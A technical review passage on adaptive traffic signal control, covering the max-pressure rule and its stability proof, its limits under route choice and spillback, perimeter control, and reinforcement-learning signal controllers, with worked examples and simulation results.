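Other researchers have reproduced part of this work. Kühnel, Thunig and Nagel (2018), in *Implementing an adaptive traffic signal control algorithm in an agent-based transport simulation*, rebuilt the algorithm in MATSim, which simulates individual travellers. They found it stable and generally better than fixed timing, but they tested only a single intersection and so did not check the claim about networks. In a follow-up, Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel wrote that the published algorithm could not handle real streets, and they extended it to cover several lanes per signal, combined phases, minimum greens and short periods of overload. Rausch, Lämmer and Treiber (2018), in *Self-Healing Road Networks*, dropped the assumption that roads never fill. During incidents, their signals shorten or skip greens that would send more cars into a congested road.

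Some local rules other than clearing rules also fail. In *Stability and Instability of the MaxWeight Policy*, Bramson, D'Auria and Walton (2019) studied MaxWeight, which compares queues afresh at every step. For each combination of queues that can be served together, MaxWeight multiplies each queue's length by its service rate and adds the products. It then serves the combination with the largest total. Researchers had long known that, in networks where jobs leave after a single service, MaxWeight can handle any load that some rule could handle.

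Bramson and colleagues proved that MaxWeight can be unstable when jobs move on to a second queue. Their network has two stations with traffic in both directions. At each step, a station serves either up to six jobs from its 30 entry queues or one job from the queue fed by the other station. If the entry queues are about equally long, MaxWeight serves them only when their total exceeds five times the length of the other queue. New jobs therefore pile up at one station while the other runs short of work, and the queues grow without limit at a load of only 0.68. The proof rules out a general guarantee of stability for signals that use only their own queue lengths in this way, but no intersection has 30 separate entry queues, so it does not imply that a particular city's signals would fail.

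Dividing each queue's weight by its long-run traffic load restored stability. As with the stabilising rule, each controller needs the expected average traffic as an input. Rules that switch signals frequently also lose time with each switch. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling for Multi-Hop Networked Transportation Systems With Switch-Over Delay* (2017) proposes a rule that switches less readily. In heavy simulated traffic, this rule cut average delay by more than 40% compared with a fixed plan based on perfect traffic statistics.

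Another way to stabilise the network is to give each controller the lengths of the queues its traffic will join. BackPressure, a close relative of MaxWeight, subtracts the next queue downstream from the queue waiting to be served, so a station gives less priority to jobs bound for a long queue. This rule has maximum stability without requiring data on inflows, although it does require the share of traffic that goes to each next queue. *C-MP* (2024) proves the same property for a traffic version that also coordinates neighbouring signals.

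## Max pressure, a local rule with a network guarantee

Max pressure is BackPressure adapted to road traffic. At each step, every signal gives green to the phase with the largest total pressure (waiting queue minus downstream queue), weighted by saturation flow. Although each signal is controlled separately, together they can serve any traffic that a central planner could, provided that drivers keep to fixed routes and roads never fill up.

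### From radio links to traffic signals

Max pressure comes from research on radio networks in which messages hop from station to station. Only certain sets of links can transmit at the same time, much as only certain traffic movements can have a green light together. In 1992 Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides proved that such a network carries as much traffic as possible if it gives priority to links with a large backlog at the sending end and a small one at the receiving end. In 2005 J. G. Dai and Wuqin Lin introduced "maximum pressure policies" for a broader class of processing networks. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, credit Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2012) and Pravin Varaiya (2013) with independently adapting the idea to traffic signals.

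The radio proof did not carry over directly to traffic, as Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues (2014) explain in *Throughput Optimal Distributed Traffic Signal Control*, an extended version of the 2012 paper. A radio controller chooses each message's route and sets the flow on each link, but a traffic signal can only show green, and drivers choose their own routes. They adjusted the weights to allow for this but kept the radio model's assumption of unlimited storage, which they knew was unrealistic for roads.

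### The rule

Let x(l,m) be the number of cars waiting to go from road l to road m. Varaiya's proof uses a store-and-forward model, in which cars that leave one queue immediately join the next. On a road inside the network, each queue changes on average by

x(l,m)(t+1) = x(l,m)(t) − out(l,m)(t) + r(l,m) · Σₖ out(k,l)(t)

Here out(l,m) is the number of cars that get through in one step. It is zero at red, and at green it is the smaller of the queue and the most that the green can discharge. The turning ratio r(l,m) is the share of cars on road l that continue onto road m. For roads that enter the network from outside, new arrivals replace the last term.

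At each step, the controller first computes a weight for each movement:

w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σₚ r(m,p) · x(m,p)

The sum is the average queue that a car will join on the next road. It is zero if road m leads out of the network. The controller then adds up the weights of the movements in each phase, multiplying each by its saturation flow c(l,m):

P(phase) = Σ c(l,m) · w(l,m)

The phase with the largest P gets green until the next step.

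Suppose that 20 cars are waiting to travel east–west onto a road that already holds 18, and 10 are waiting to travel north–south onto a road that holds 1. All the cars on each outgoing road are waiting for the same next movement, and the saturation flows are equal. A longest-queue rule would serve the 20 cars. Max pressure would serve the north–south cars, because their weight is 10 − 1 = 9 and the east–west weight is 20 − 18 = 2. If a green lets five cars through, serving east–west would add them to an already long queue, leaving 15 cars on the incoming road and 23 on the outgoing one. Serving north–south would leave 5 and 6. Max pressure would choose east–west only if its saturation flow were more than 4.5 times that of north–south.

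Wongpiromsarn's group counts all the cars on each road, while Varaiya counts a separate queue for each turn. *Back-pressure traffic signal control* (2014) describes the two controllers as algorithmically equivalent, but they can make different choices when traffic divides. If half of the 18 cars were waiting to turn left and half to go straight on, and arriving cars split in the same way, each arriving car would join a queue of 9. Varaiya's east–west weight would then be 11, and that movement would go first.

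### Why separate choices add up

The stability proof measures congestion by the sum of the squared queue lengths, which weights long queues heavily. In the original example, this sum starts at 825. Five cars going east–west would raise it to 855, and five going north–south would lower it to 785.

Consider signals A and B in a row, with Q₁ cars waiting at A and Q₂ on the road between them. Cars leave the network after B. If A lets u cars through and B lets v through, and no new cars arrive, the sum of squares changes by

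−2u(Q₁ − Q₂) − 2vQ₂ + u² + (u − v)²

The last two terms stay small however long the queues become, because a green can discharge only so many cars. The first two grow with the queues. Of these, A's choice affects only u(Q₁ − Q₂) and B's affects only vQ₂. Each signal can therefore maximise its own term without knowing what the other will do, and no joint plan could make their sum larger. These two terms are the pressures that the rule compares.

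When A chooses a phase, detectors on the road can measure Q₂. Its value depends on B's earlier decisions, but B's current decision will change it only for the next step.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues regroup the terms in the same way for any network:

Σₐ Qₐ · (outₐ − inₐ) = Σ₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ flowₐᵦ · (Qₐ − Qᵦ)

The left side sums over roads, and the right side sums over movements. Each movement passes through one intersection, so its flow depends on one signal's choice. For sixteen signals with eight phases each, the controllers can find the best of 280 trillion joint actions by computing only 128 phase pressures in total.

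To turn this into a guarantee, the proof needs a definition of feasible demand. With fixed turning ratios, the traffic entering the network determines the average flow fₗ on every road. Demand is feasible if some mix of phases gives every movement more capacity than it needs:

fₗ · r(l,m) < c(l,m) · g(l,m)

where g(l,m) is the share of time that the movement has green. If demand lies outside this range (and not just on its edge), queues grow under any control method, even one that knows all future arrivals.

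Now imagine a controller that knows the average inflows and picks phases at random in suitable proportions. For feasible demand, these proportions can be chosen so that every road's average outflow exceeds its inflow by some margin ε. Max pressure does at least as well as this imaginary controller on the regrouped sum at every step. The expected change in the sum of squares is therefore at most

B − 2ε · ΣQ

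where the constant B covers the terms that do not grow with the queues. Once the total queue ΣQ exceeds B/2ε, the sum of squares tends to fall. Adding up the changes over a long period shows that the average total queue cannot exceed B/2ε. This is maximum stability. The imaginary controller exists only in the proof.

The guarantee covers Lämmer's two intersections, where the clearing rule failed at a load of 0.9. Under max pressure, the western signal stops sending cars east once the turning queue there is as long as the queue waiting to enter. The eastern signal is then less likely to give the turning cars a long green while its own entrance fills up.

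Max pressure therefore gives each signal a score aligned with a network-wide measure. With some aligned scores, two signals may both need to change before either change helps. This cannot happen with max pressure within a single step, because neither signal's choice affects the other's score. However, the measure is a bound on the next change in squared queues, whereas the city cares about travel time. Many learned controllers use pressure as a reward, but Al Asif and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not apply to them, since a learned policy need not choose the phase with the highest pressure.

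### What bounded queues leave open

Bounded queues can still be long. If 2 cars enter the network each second and 600 are waiting on average, the average car waits 300 seconds in total. If only 60 are waiting on average, it waits 30 seconds. Both cases are consistent with maximum stability. The limit B/2ε also doubles whenever the spare capacity ε halves.

Several versions of max pressure have the same guarantee but produce different delays. Al Asif and colleagues compared six versions on a simulated grid of 64 intersections at a load of 0.56. The versions proven to have maximum stability include the original rule, one that measures delay instead of queue length, and one that gives more weight to cars near the intersection. This last version had the lowest average delay in most of the tests, but it needs the most data.

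The time between decisions mattered for every version, and the best interval varied widely. In theory, a step should last as long as the drive along one road, which was 15 seconds on this grid. Each phase change took 5 seconds of yellow and red, so a switch at the start of a 6-second step would leave only one second of green. Varaiya's original proof does not account for this lost time. Later rules that favour the current phase, such as the version that switches less readily, restore the guarantee when switching takes time.

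Max pressure also does not guarantee fairness to individual drivers. A single car on a side street has a weight of 1 if the road ahead is empty, and this weight rises only when another car arrives, however long the driver has waited. On a quiet street, the first driver may therefore wait a long time.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found long individual waits when they simulated 14 signals in Singapore's Marina Bay. They compared two max-pressure controllers with their own version of SCATS, an adaptive system that many cities use. One max-pressure controller could give a whole time slot to a single phase, while the other had to give each phase between 15% and 70% of the slot. The table shows delays in seconds, first for traffic calibrated to match real conditions and then for a changed pattern of trips.

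| Controller | Average, calibrated | Longest, calibrated | Average, changed | Longest, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCATS-like | 253 | 2,324 | 277 | 7,954 |
| Max pressure, no limits | 249 | 2,387 | 172 | 2,430 |
| Max pressure, with limits | 202 | 1,324 | 123 | 558 |

With calibrated traffic, unrestricted max pressure barely reduced the average delay, and one driver was delayed by 40 minutes. The limits on green time reduced both the average and the longest delay. The paper suggests that the limits may have helped because the simulated detectors missed lane changes, which made the queue counts inaccurate, and such errors have less effect on a controller that serves every phase. The gains were larger with changed traffic partly because the SCATS-like controller had been tuned for the original trips.

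Other versions address long waits directly. Jake Robbennolt and colleagues (2022) set a maximum time between greens for each phase. Hao Liu and Vikash Gayah (2023) count all the delay that waiting cars have built up on the road, so even a lone car counts for more the longer it waits. According to Al Asif and colleagues, neither version has a proof of maximum stability.

Many engineers also want signals to follow a fixed order of phases, because a phase out of order can surprise drivers. Michael Levin and colleagues (2020) proved stability for a version of max pressure with a fixed order and a maximum cycle length, but it can serve a smaller range of demand. In simulations, controllers that can choose any phase have generally produced less delay.

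### Keeping platoons together

Max pressure does not plan for green waves and may split a moving platoon. *C-MP* illustrates this with seven cars on a main road, three of which have just passed a signal and four of which are about to follow. The rule subtracts the three cars ahead from the four behind, giving the main road a weight of 1. Three cars are waiting on the side street, so the signal turns red for the main road and splits the platoon, even though the cars ahead are moving and would soon be out of the way.

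The paper's remedy is to take speed into account. With v the average speed of the cars on a movement and v_f the speed of free-flowing traffic, the weight becomes

x(l,m) · (1 + β·v/v_f) − Σₚ r(m,p) · x(m,p) · (1 − α·v/v_f)

where each v refers to the cars counted in the same term. Moving cars count for more as they approach the signal and for less once they have passed it. If all seven cars are moving at full speed and α = 1, the three ahead no longer count. The main road's weight is then at least 4, and the platoon stays together. When all cars are stopped, the formula reduces to ordinary max pressure.

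*Smoothing-MP* (Xu, Barman and Levin, 2024) uses a simpler method. When a signal on a chosen corridor gives green, the next signal along the corridor adds a fixed bonus to that direction's pressure in the following step. This preserves maximum stability because the bonus, which can matter a great deal when queues are short, becomes negligible as they grow, so in the proof it only increases the constant B. *C-MP* objects that on a long road the platoon may not arrive by the next step, and that the method cannot coordinate both directions at once. In simulations, stronger coordination generally made conditions worse for conflicting directions.

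Both methods leave the final choice to each signal. In Coordinated Maximum Pressure-plus-Penalty (CMPP), which Vinzenz Tütsch and colleagues proposed in 2024, neighbouring intersections choose phases together. Each intersection plans phases for itself and its neighbours, with penalties for overlong queues and for repeatedly serving the same phase. Because these plans overlap, several intersections may propose different phases for the same signal, and they resolve the conflict by repeated negotiation or by majority vote. CMPP had shorter travel times than ordinary max pressure in simulation, but its signals must exchange proposals as well as measure queues.

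Explicit coordination is not always necessary. In the Singapore simulation with changed trips, cars stopped about seven times each under the SCATS-like controller and about once under max pressure. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the result as a green wave. A green wave can form because a signal that has just received a platoon has a long queue upstream and often a short one downstream, but the stability theorem does not guarantee it.

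### When drivers change their routes

The theorem assumes that the turning ratios stay the same whatever the signals do. In practice, a longer green makes a street faster, so more drivers use it. *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* (Smith, 1979) showed that this response can severely reduce a network's capacity when engineers set the signals by Webster's method. Suppose drivers can choose between a short, narrow street and a longer, wider road. They prefer the short street, so it becomes busy and receives more green, which attracts still more drivers to the route with less capacity.

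Smith's alternative, called P0, gives more green to phases with a high value of

Σ (saturation flow × delay per car)

*Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability* (Smith, Liu and Mounce, 2015) compares P0 with a smoothed version of max pressure that gradually shifts green time towards the phase with more pressure. In the paper's example, drivers choose between a main street and three longer bypasses that meet it at one signal. At green, the main street can discharge 2 cars a second and each bypass 1. All three bypasses have green together, for at most 4/7 of the time. The road beyond the signal is always clear, so the downstream part of the pressure is zero.

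The paper gives the driving times as symbols. The table uses 60, 70, 80 and 90 seconds, with a demand of 2.4 cars a second. It shows the state P0 settles into, with the main street green 60% of the time and the bypasses 40%.

| Route | Driving time (s) | Cars per second | Delay at signal (s) | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 60 | 1.2 | 60 | 72 |
| First bypass | 70 | 0.4 | 50 | 20 |
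| Second bypass | 80 | 0.4 | 40 | 16 |
| Third bypass | 90 | 0.4 | 30 | 12 |

Every route takes 120 seconds, so no driver has a reason to switch. P0 leaves the signal unchanged because its pressures are equal, at 2 × 60 = 120 for the main street and 50 + 40 + 30 = 120 for the bypasses. Max pressure, however, multiplies saturation flow by queue length, which gives 2 × 72 = 144 for the main street and 20 + 16 + 12 = 48 for the bypasses, so green shifts to the main street. The signal can then discharge fewer than 2.4 cars a second, and queues grow everywhere. Drivers keep switching routes to equalize travel times, but the main street's pressure remains higher. Eventually the main street gets all the green, and capacity falls to 2 cars a second.

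The difference arises because a street with more green has a longer queue for the same delay per car. Max pressure then gives that street even more green because its queue is longer. P0 responds to the delay itself. As delays rise equally on all routes, the bypasses' pressure increases faster under P0 because together they can discharge 3 cars a second, compared with 2 for the main street.

This does not contradict the stability theorem. If 0.9 cars a second always used the main street and 0.5 always used each bypass, the load would be 0.9/2 + 0.5/1 = 0.95, and max pressure would keep the queues bounded. But drivers on the bypasses would then switch to the faster main street. The failure also depends on the cap on the bypasses' green. Without the cap, a signal that started with enough green on the bypasses would keep adding more, and all the traffic could get through.

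Smith and colleagues proved a more general result for P0 in a model without explicit queues, showing that travel costs stay bounded for any steady demand within capacity as drivers and signals adjust from day to day. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* (2019) reports the same contrast between the two rules in a simple network with route choice. It also gives two simple networks in which neither rule maximises throughput once demand exceeds capacity.

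P0 has its own problems at moderate demand. In *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two routes and one signal and found that the same demand can lead to several stable patterns with different total travel times. Which pattern emerges can depend on whether traffic has been rising or falling, so after a rush hour the network may stay in a slower pattern than it had at the same demand before.

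Michael Smith and Richard Mounce (2024) tested whether signals should count downstream queues when drivers can reroute. As Al Asif and colleagues recount, their network had two signals, two pairs of origins and destinations, and four routes. When signals counted downstream pressure, delay rose at one intersection and did not fall at the other once drivers had settled on their routes. The finding held for rules based on delay and for a modified version of max pressure. Al Asif and colleagues caution that it comes from one network under restrictive assumptions, and that ignoring downstream queues in heavy congestion makes blocked roads more likely. Still, it shows that subtracting the next queue, which the proof for fixed routes requires, can be counterproductive when routes change.

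### A few signals or all of them

Cities seldom replace every controller at once, and doing so may not give the shortest travel times. Tanveer Ahmed and colleagues (2024) simulated a real network of 33 intersections. They used a delay-based version of max pressure with a fixed order of phases at some signals and fixed timing at the rest. A search program proposed sets of signals to convert, simulated the traffic for each set and gradually favoured choices that reduced total travel time. Al Asif and colleagues give the results:

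| Signals with max pressure | Reduction in total travel time |
|---|---|
| 8, chosen by the search | 10.39% |
| 20, chosen by the search | 11.35% |
| All 33 | 8.2% |

Converting the other 25 signals after the best eight therefore made traffic slower on balance. This is consistent with the stability theorem, which does not rank control methods that all keep queues bounded. The intersections with the longest queues or delays were not always the best to convert. There are about 14 million ways to choose eight signals out of 33, and a search that keeps the best simulated result may partly fit the traffic it was tested on. Before relying on the two-point advantage, a city would need to check that the same eight signals do as well with different traffic.

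In another simulation, Xiaolong Xue and colleagues (2025) converted eight of 18 signals. Converting the eight with the largest individual benefits reduced delay more than converting the eight along the main road. Simanta Barman and Michael Levin (2023) studied how much traffic could grow before queues became unstable. In their model of downtown Austin, a few well-placed max-pressure signals substantially raised this limit. Converting more signals reduced queues and travel times further, unlike in the 33-intersection study. The best number of signals to convert depends on the network and on whether the aim is to carry more traffic or to shorten trips at current traffic levels.

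Field trials have been small. Pedro Mercader and colleagues (2020) tested a version of max pressure that uses travel times at one intersection in Jerusalem, where travel times fell about 4% compared with the previous fixed plan. Razi Zoabi and Jack Haddad (2025) tested a similar controller at a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, where queues were shorter than under the existing detector-based signal.

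Vinayak Dixit and colleagues (2020) ran a larger trial, at seven intersections in India and Indonesia, and used delay estimates from crowdsourced data. The largest reductions in delay on individual approaches ranged from 12% to 30%. But their controller ignored downstream traffic, so the trial did not test the comparison of upstream and downstream queues that gives max pressure its guarantee.

Minnesota Transportation Research's *Refining max pressure traffic signal control to improve traffic flow* (2025) describes a project that follows simulations in which max pressure substantially reduced delays at seven intersections in Hennepin County. It describes the rule as proven to maximise throughput for an entire city. That guarantee holds only under the theorem's assumptions, and none of the trials in Israel, India or Indonesia tested it on a whole network of max-pressure signals.

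## Full roads, spillback and gridlock

The guarantee for max pressure assumes that a road can hold any number of cars. Real roads fill up, sometimes during a single red light, and drivers at the intersection behind then can't enter the full road even when their light is green.

### How a road fills and a block locks

*Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Gregoire, Qian and colleagues, 2013) allows 7.5 metres for each queued car: 5 metres for the car and 2.5 for the gap. A 300-metre lane therefore stores 40 cars. If cars enter at 1,800 an hour, roughly the saturation flow of one lane, while the light at the far end is red, the lane gains a car every two seconds and is full after 80 seconds. A smaller imbalance also fills the lane, but more slowly. With 900 cars an hour entering on average and 800 leaving, it takes 24 minutes.

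After the light at the far end turns green, the entrance stays blocked until the last car in the queue moves. If each driver starts one second after the driver in front, the last of the 40 cars stands still for the first 40 seconds of the green.

Spillback starts when a road is too full for another car to enter. Drivers heading for that road wait at the stop line of the intersection behind it, or stop in the middle of the intersection and block the cross street as well. Drivers behind them are stuck too, even if the roads they want have plenty of room. Separate turning lanes help only up to a point, as Li and Jabari (2018) explain in *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks*, because the lanes usually branch off near the intersection and a long queue for one blocks the way into the others. The roads leading into the intersection then fill up, and the blockage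 spreads back to the next intersection upstream.

Gridlock occurs when a chain of blocked roads forms a loop. Suppose four one-way roads around a city block are each full, with 40 cars, and the first car on each road needs to turn into the next. None of the 160 cars can move, whichever lights are green. Li and Jabari give a similar example in which the network can serve no new traffic under any signal plan. Only rerouting drivers would clear it.

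Some drivers want to leave the block, which can keep the traffic moving. Each time the first car on a road leaves, a space opens and moves back to the entrance of that road. If a car already on the block takes the space, another opens behind it and traffic keeps circulating. If a car from outside takes it, the block is as full as before. When outside cars keep taking the spaces, eventually the first car on each of the four roads needs the next road. The signal at each corner determines which car gets the space, but a controller rewarded for short queues at its own corner receives the same reward either way, because both choices shorten a queue there by one car.

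### Why a local reward registers the harm late

The damage is sudden because the first 40 cars on the lane do not slow the intersection behind it, which can discharge at saturation flow until the lane is full. After that, it can discharge only as fast as spaces open on the lane, and none open during a long red at the far end.

Suppose signal A feeds this lane and signal B stands at its far end. The lane takes 80 seconds to fill, or 16 decisions at one every five seconds. Until it is full, the growing queue lowers only B's reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future blockage at A's exit counts less than a fifth as much as a queue at A now.

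B's penalty for this lane is also capped. If B's reward is minus the number of queued cars on its approaches, the lane can never lower that reward by more than 40, however many drivers are waiting further back. If B's own timing causes the jam, B's penalty for the lane stops growing just as the jam starts to spread, and A's reward falls instead. A penalty for accumulated waiting time would keep growing, but it would still leave out drivers who have not yet reached B's approach.

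*Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (Hu and Smith, 2017) describes a system in use in Pittsburgh. Each of its 50 intersections schedules its green lights to minimise the delay of approaching groups of cars, and sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic heading their way. In the first field test, travel times fell by 25% and waiting times by 40%. But the method became less effective as roads approached capacity. Hu and Smith suggest that long queues make arrival times hard to predict. In the extreme case, each approach holds one unbroken stream of cars, which leaves little to schedule.

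The proposed remedy gives more weight to delay in phases with long queues. It also raises a phase's weight when neighbouring intersections have cars to send and lowers it when the roads ahead are already crowded. In a simulation of a real road network in heavy traffic, this cut average waiting times by 60%. The change gave each signal both new information and a different objective, so the result does not show which of the two reduced the waits.

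### The macroscopic fundamental diagram

The macroscopic fundamental diagram plots traffic flow across a whole district against the number of vehicles in it. According to Al Asif and colleagues, the curve typically rises to a peak at a critical number of vehicles and then falls. Beyond that number, extra vehicles reduce the flow for everyone, and the network may end in gridlock. Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo published a measured example of the diagram in 2008.

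In a hypothetical district, trips finish fastest, at 60 a minute, when 3,000 cars are on the roads. Above that number, the rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero at 7,500 cars. If 50 cars enter each minute and 3,000 are already on the roads, the number of cars falls by 10 a minute. But if a burst of traffic has pushed the number up to 4,500, only 40 trips finish each minute, so the number grows by 10 a minute, which lowers the rate further. Above 3,750 cars, the district can recover only if fewer cars enter, even though the same inflow caused no trouble before the burst.

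Such a curve is reliable only if congestion is spread fairly evenly. If the same 4,500 cars crowd into one corner of the district, they will block more intersections than the average suggests.

### Green for cars that cannot move

The max-pressure proof assumes that waiting cars can leave whenever their signal is green. When the road ahead is full, no cars can move, but the rule still ranks the phase as if they could.

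Gregoire and colleagues proved that this can waste a green even when other cars could use it. In their model, which counts all the cars on a road and treats negative pressures as zero, consider an intersection with two possible movements:

| Movement | Cars waiting | Cars on the road ahead | Space on the road ahead | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | 60 | 40 | none | 20 |
| North–south | 10 | 15 | 65 cars | 0 |

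Max pressure gives green to east–west, where no cars can move. More cars arrive behind them, which raises the pressure of the blocked movement and favors the same choice even more strongly. The north–south queue also grows, although the road ahead of it has room for 65 more cars. This can continue until both incoming roads are full.

The error arises because the short road ahead can hold only 40 cars, so even when it is full, it has fewer cars than the long queue and the blocked movement still has positive pressure. If all roads had the same capacity, a full road would hold at least as many cars as any road feeding it, and the blocked movement would have a pressure of zero. A simulation on a uniform grid is therefore a poor test for this fault.

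### Pressure that takes capacity into account

The simplest fix is to divide each queue by the capacity of its road. Suppose the 60 east–west cars are on a road that holds 120 and the ten north–south cars are on one that holds 40. The east–west pressure becomes 60/120 − 40/40 = −0.5, which counts as zero, and the north–south pressure becomes 10/40 − 15/80 ≈ 0.06. The signal now gives the green light to the north–south cars, which have room to move.

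This creates an unfairness in light traffic, when no road is close to full. One car on the 40-car road adds three times as much pressure as one on the 120-car road, for no good reason. Gregoire and colleagues therefore propose a curve that starts with the same slope for all roads and becomes steeper as a road fills:

P(Q) = [Q/C∞ + (2 − C/C∞)·(Q/C)^m] / [1 + (Q/C)^(m−1)]

Here Q is the number of cars on the road and C is its capacity. The constant C∞ sets the slope for nearly empty roads, m sets the shape of the curve, and pressure never exceeds 1. With the values from their simulation (m = 2 and C∞ = 200), the pressures are:

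| Cars on the road | Road for 40 cars | Road for 120 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

A full road has a pressure of 1, and no road feeding it can have more, so a blocked movement never has a positive pressure. If ties go to a movement that can flow, some cars will get through whenever cars are waiting with room ahead, a property called work conservation.

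The capacity-aware rule was tested in SUMO on a network of one- and two-lane roads, with homes in the north and workplaces in the south. With a population of 10,000, it performed about as well as ordinary max pressure and an untuned fixed cycle. With 27,000, the two pressure rules still performed about equally, but both beat the fixed cycle. With 33,000 and 39,000, the capacity-aware rule did better than ordinary max pressure. At one intersection, ordinary max pressure kept giving green to cars turning left from a two-lane road into a full one-lane road, whereas the capacity-aware rule would give green to cars going straight on.

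Work conservation does not prevent gridlock. A signal that lets an outside car take the last space on a crowded block is using its green, but it may also complete a loop of full roads in which no car can move. Al Asif and colleagues list the rule's maximum stability as not established for roads of limited capacity. Gregoire and colleagues themselves expect congestion to spread when demand is too high, and suggest that groups of neighbouring signals would then need joint control.

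### Pressure that takes position into account

Comparing the number of cars on a road with its capacity doesn't show where the free space is. When a full road gets a green light, the first cars drive off while those at the entrance are still waiting to move, so the road is no longer full but no car can enter it yet. On the road leading into the intersection, the cars with a green light may be far from the stop line or stuck behind a queue for another turning lane.

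Li and Jabari address this by weighting each car by its position. On the incoming road, a car at the stop line counts as 1 and a car at the entrance as 0, with the weight changing evenly in between. The weights are reversed on the outgoing road. Twenty cars spread over the first half of the outgoing road count as 15, because they are close to blocking the entrance, while twenty spread over the second half count as 5. Ordinary max pressure counts 20 in both cases.

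The rule also replaces the saturation flow with the expected flow, which is the smaller of what the incoming road can send and what the outgoing road can accept. A phase with a blocked exit therefore scores zero, no matter how long its queue is. Oddly, the formula uses the absolute value of the pressure difference, so a movement into a much more crowded road can also get a high weight as long as that road's entrance is clear.

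Li and Jabari prove maximum stability in a model where roads inside the network have limited space and entry roads have unlimited space. An overload therefore appears as a queue that keeps growing at the edge of the network. The proof covers only feasible demand, which is zero in their gridlock example, so it doesn't apply once a loop has closed. In their simulations, their rule produced less delay than fixed timing, ordinary max pressure and the capacity-aware version, and it slowed the spread of congestion.

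The controller needs data on how cars are distributed along every road. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2025 version that estimates this from two detectors per road, with nearly identical results.

### What the 64-intersection comparison can show

Al Asif and colleagues compared six versions of max pressure on a simulated grid, including both of these repairs. The other four used queue length, recent delay, total delay and travel time. The researchers ran each version with seven decision intervals and five random seeds per interval. The position-weighted rule usually performed best, while the capacity-aware rule performed almost exactly like the original.

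The design of the test explains much of this second result. All the roads were 300 metres long with three lanes, so they had the same capacity, and dividing every queue by the same number does not change which phase ranks first. All six versions also had an extra rule that set a movement's weight to zero if a road ahead was full, so even the original had basic protection against spillback. At a load of 0.56, the roads would seldom have filled anyway.

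Al Asif and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about which version is best, because the results are specific to this network and these settings. They say the comparison shows that such tests need careful design.

Even a check for full roads can miss a blockage. In one example from their simulation, the first car in a left-turn queue was heading for the leftmost lane of the next road. That lane was jammed, so everyone behind the car had to wait. The other lanes had room, so the road appeared able to take more traffic when averaged over all lanes, and the phase kept a high pressure.

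### Holding cars outside a crowded district

Perimeter control keeps a district near the peak of its macroscopic fundamental diagram by shortening the greens of inbound traffic at its edge. Anastasios Kouvelas and colleagues (2018) used a feedback controller to regulate traffic between districts and ran a form of max pressure at selected intersections inside them. Reduced to a single district, their controller has the form

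u(t) = u(t−1) − K_P·[n(t) − n(t−1)] − K_I·[n(t) − n̂]

where u is the inflow allowed, n is the number of cars in the district and n̂ is the target. The two constants determine how strongly the controller reacts to a rising number of cars and to a number above the target. With hypothetical values of K_P = 0.05 and K_I = 0.02 and a target of 3,000, a rise from 3,100 to 3,200 cars cuts the inflow by 5 + 4 = 9 cars a minute.

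Dimitrios Tsitsokas and colleagues developed a similar two-layer system in *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022). Its inner signals compare queues by the share of road capacity they fill. To choose where to install max pressure, the researchers rank intersections by how full their approaches are, how unevenly the queues are spread and how much of the peak period they spend congested.

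Liu and Gayah (2024) built perimeter control into the pressure weight. In their rule, *N-MP*, a signal at the edge of the district subtracts a penalty from the weight of inbound movements whenever the district's density exceeds the critical level. For example, a penalty of 6 reduces an inbound movement's weight from 12 to 6, so a cross street with a weight of 8 gets green. The other signals work as before. Each signal is still controlled separately, although those at the edge need the average density of the whole district.

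The rule retains maximum stability as long as the penalty has an upper limit, because long queues eventually outweigh the penalty. The proof also holds with a fixed bonus for green waves, for the same reason. But the limit also weakens the protection, because once the queue outside is long enough, its pressure exceeds the penalty and cars enter the crowded district anyway.

Perimeter control requires some signals to hold longer queues to help traffic elsewhere. A controller at the perimeter whose reward counts only its own queue would learn to let the cars in. The cars held outside also need room to queue, or spillback starts there. Al Asif and colleagues add that current versions of perimeter control built into max pressure use a fixed boundary, while real congestion spreads and shifts.

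### A learning method that switches with spillback

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that signals that learn independently can reach the best result for the network as long as there is no spillback. When spillback occurs, they argue, the signals should learn together.

Their theorem states that spillback lets congestion at one intersection affect the traffic and decisions at its neighbour. The more important claim is a corollary for roads without spillback. It assumes that the next state of each intersection depends only on its own present state and action:

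P(s₁′, s₂′ | s, a) = P(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)

If each reward also depends only on its own intersection, the value of a joint action is the sum of two separate values. Each signal can then maximise its own value without reducing the total for the network.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption does not hold for two signals on the same road. Cars that leave the first signal arrive at the second, so the first signal's action affects traffic at the second even when the road between them is nearly empty. Spillback adds an effect from the second signal back to the first. The forward effect can matter a lot, as at Lämmer's two intersections, where queues grow without limit although the roads never fill. Without spillback, independent learning is therefore still not guaranteed to be optimal.

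The proposed method trains one neural network for both signals and divides its weights into four blocks:

W = [ W₁₁ W₁₂ ; W₂₁ W₂₂ ]

The blocks W₁₁ and W₂₂ belong to the individual signals, and the other two blocks connect the signals. During spillback, training updates all four blocks. At other times it updates only W₁₁ and W₂₂, which is meant to speed up learning. The connecting blocks then keep their old values, so they can still influence the signals' choices.

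The abstract and the algorithm give this rule, but the section on the method's effectiveness reverses it and updates only the separate blocks during spillback. The convergence argument also uses the reversed rule, so it does not show that the algorithm as written will converge. The formal test for spillback checks whether a car is within a certain part of the road but not whether the car has stopped, so a moving car could trigger it.

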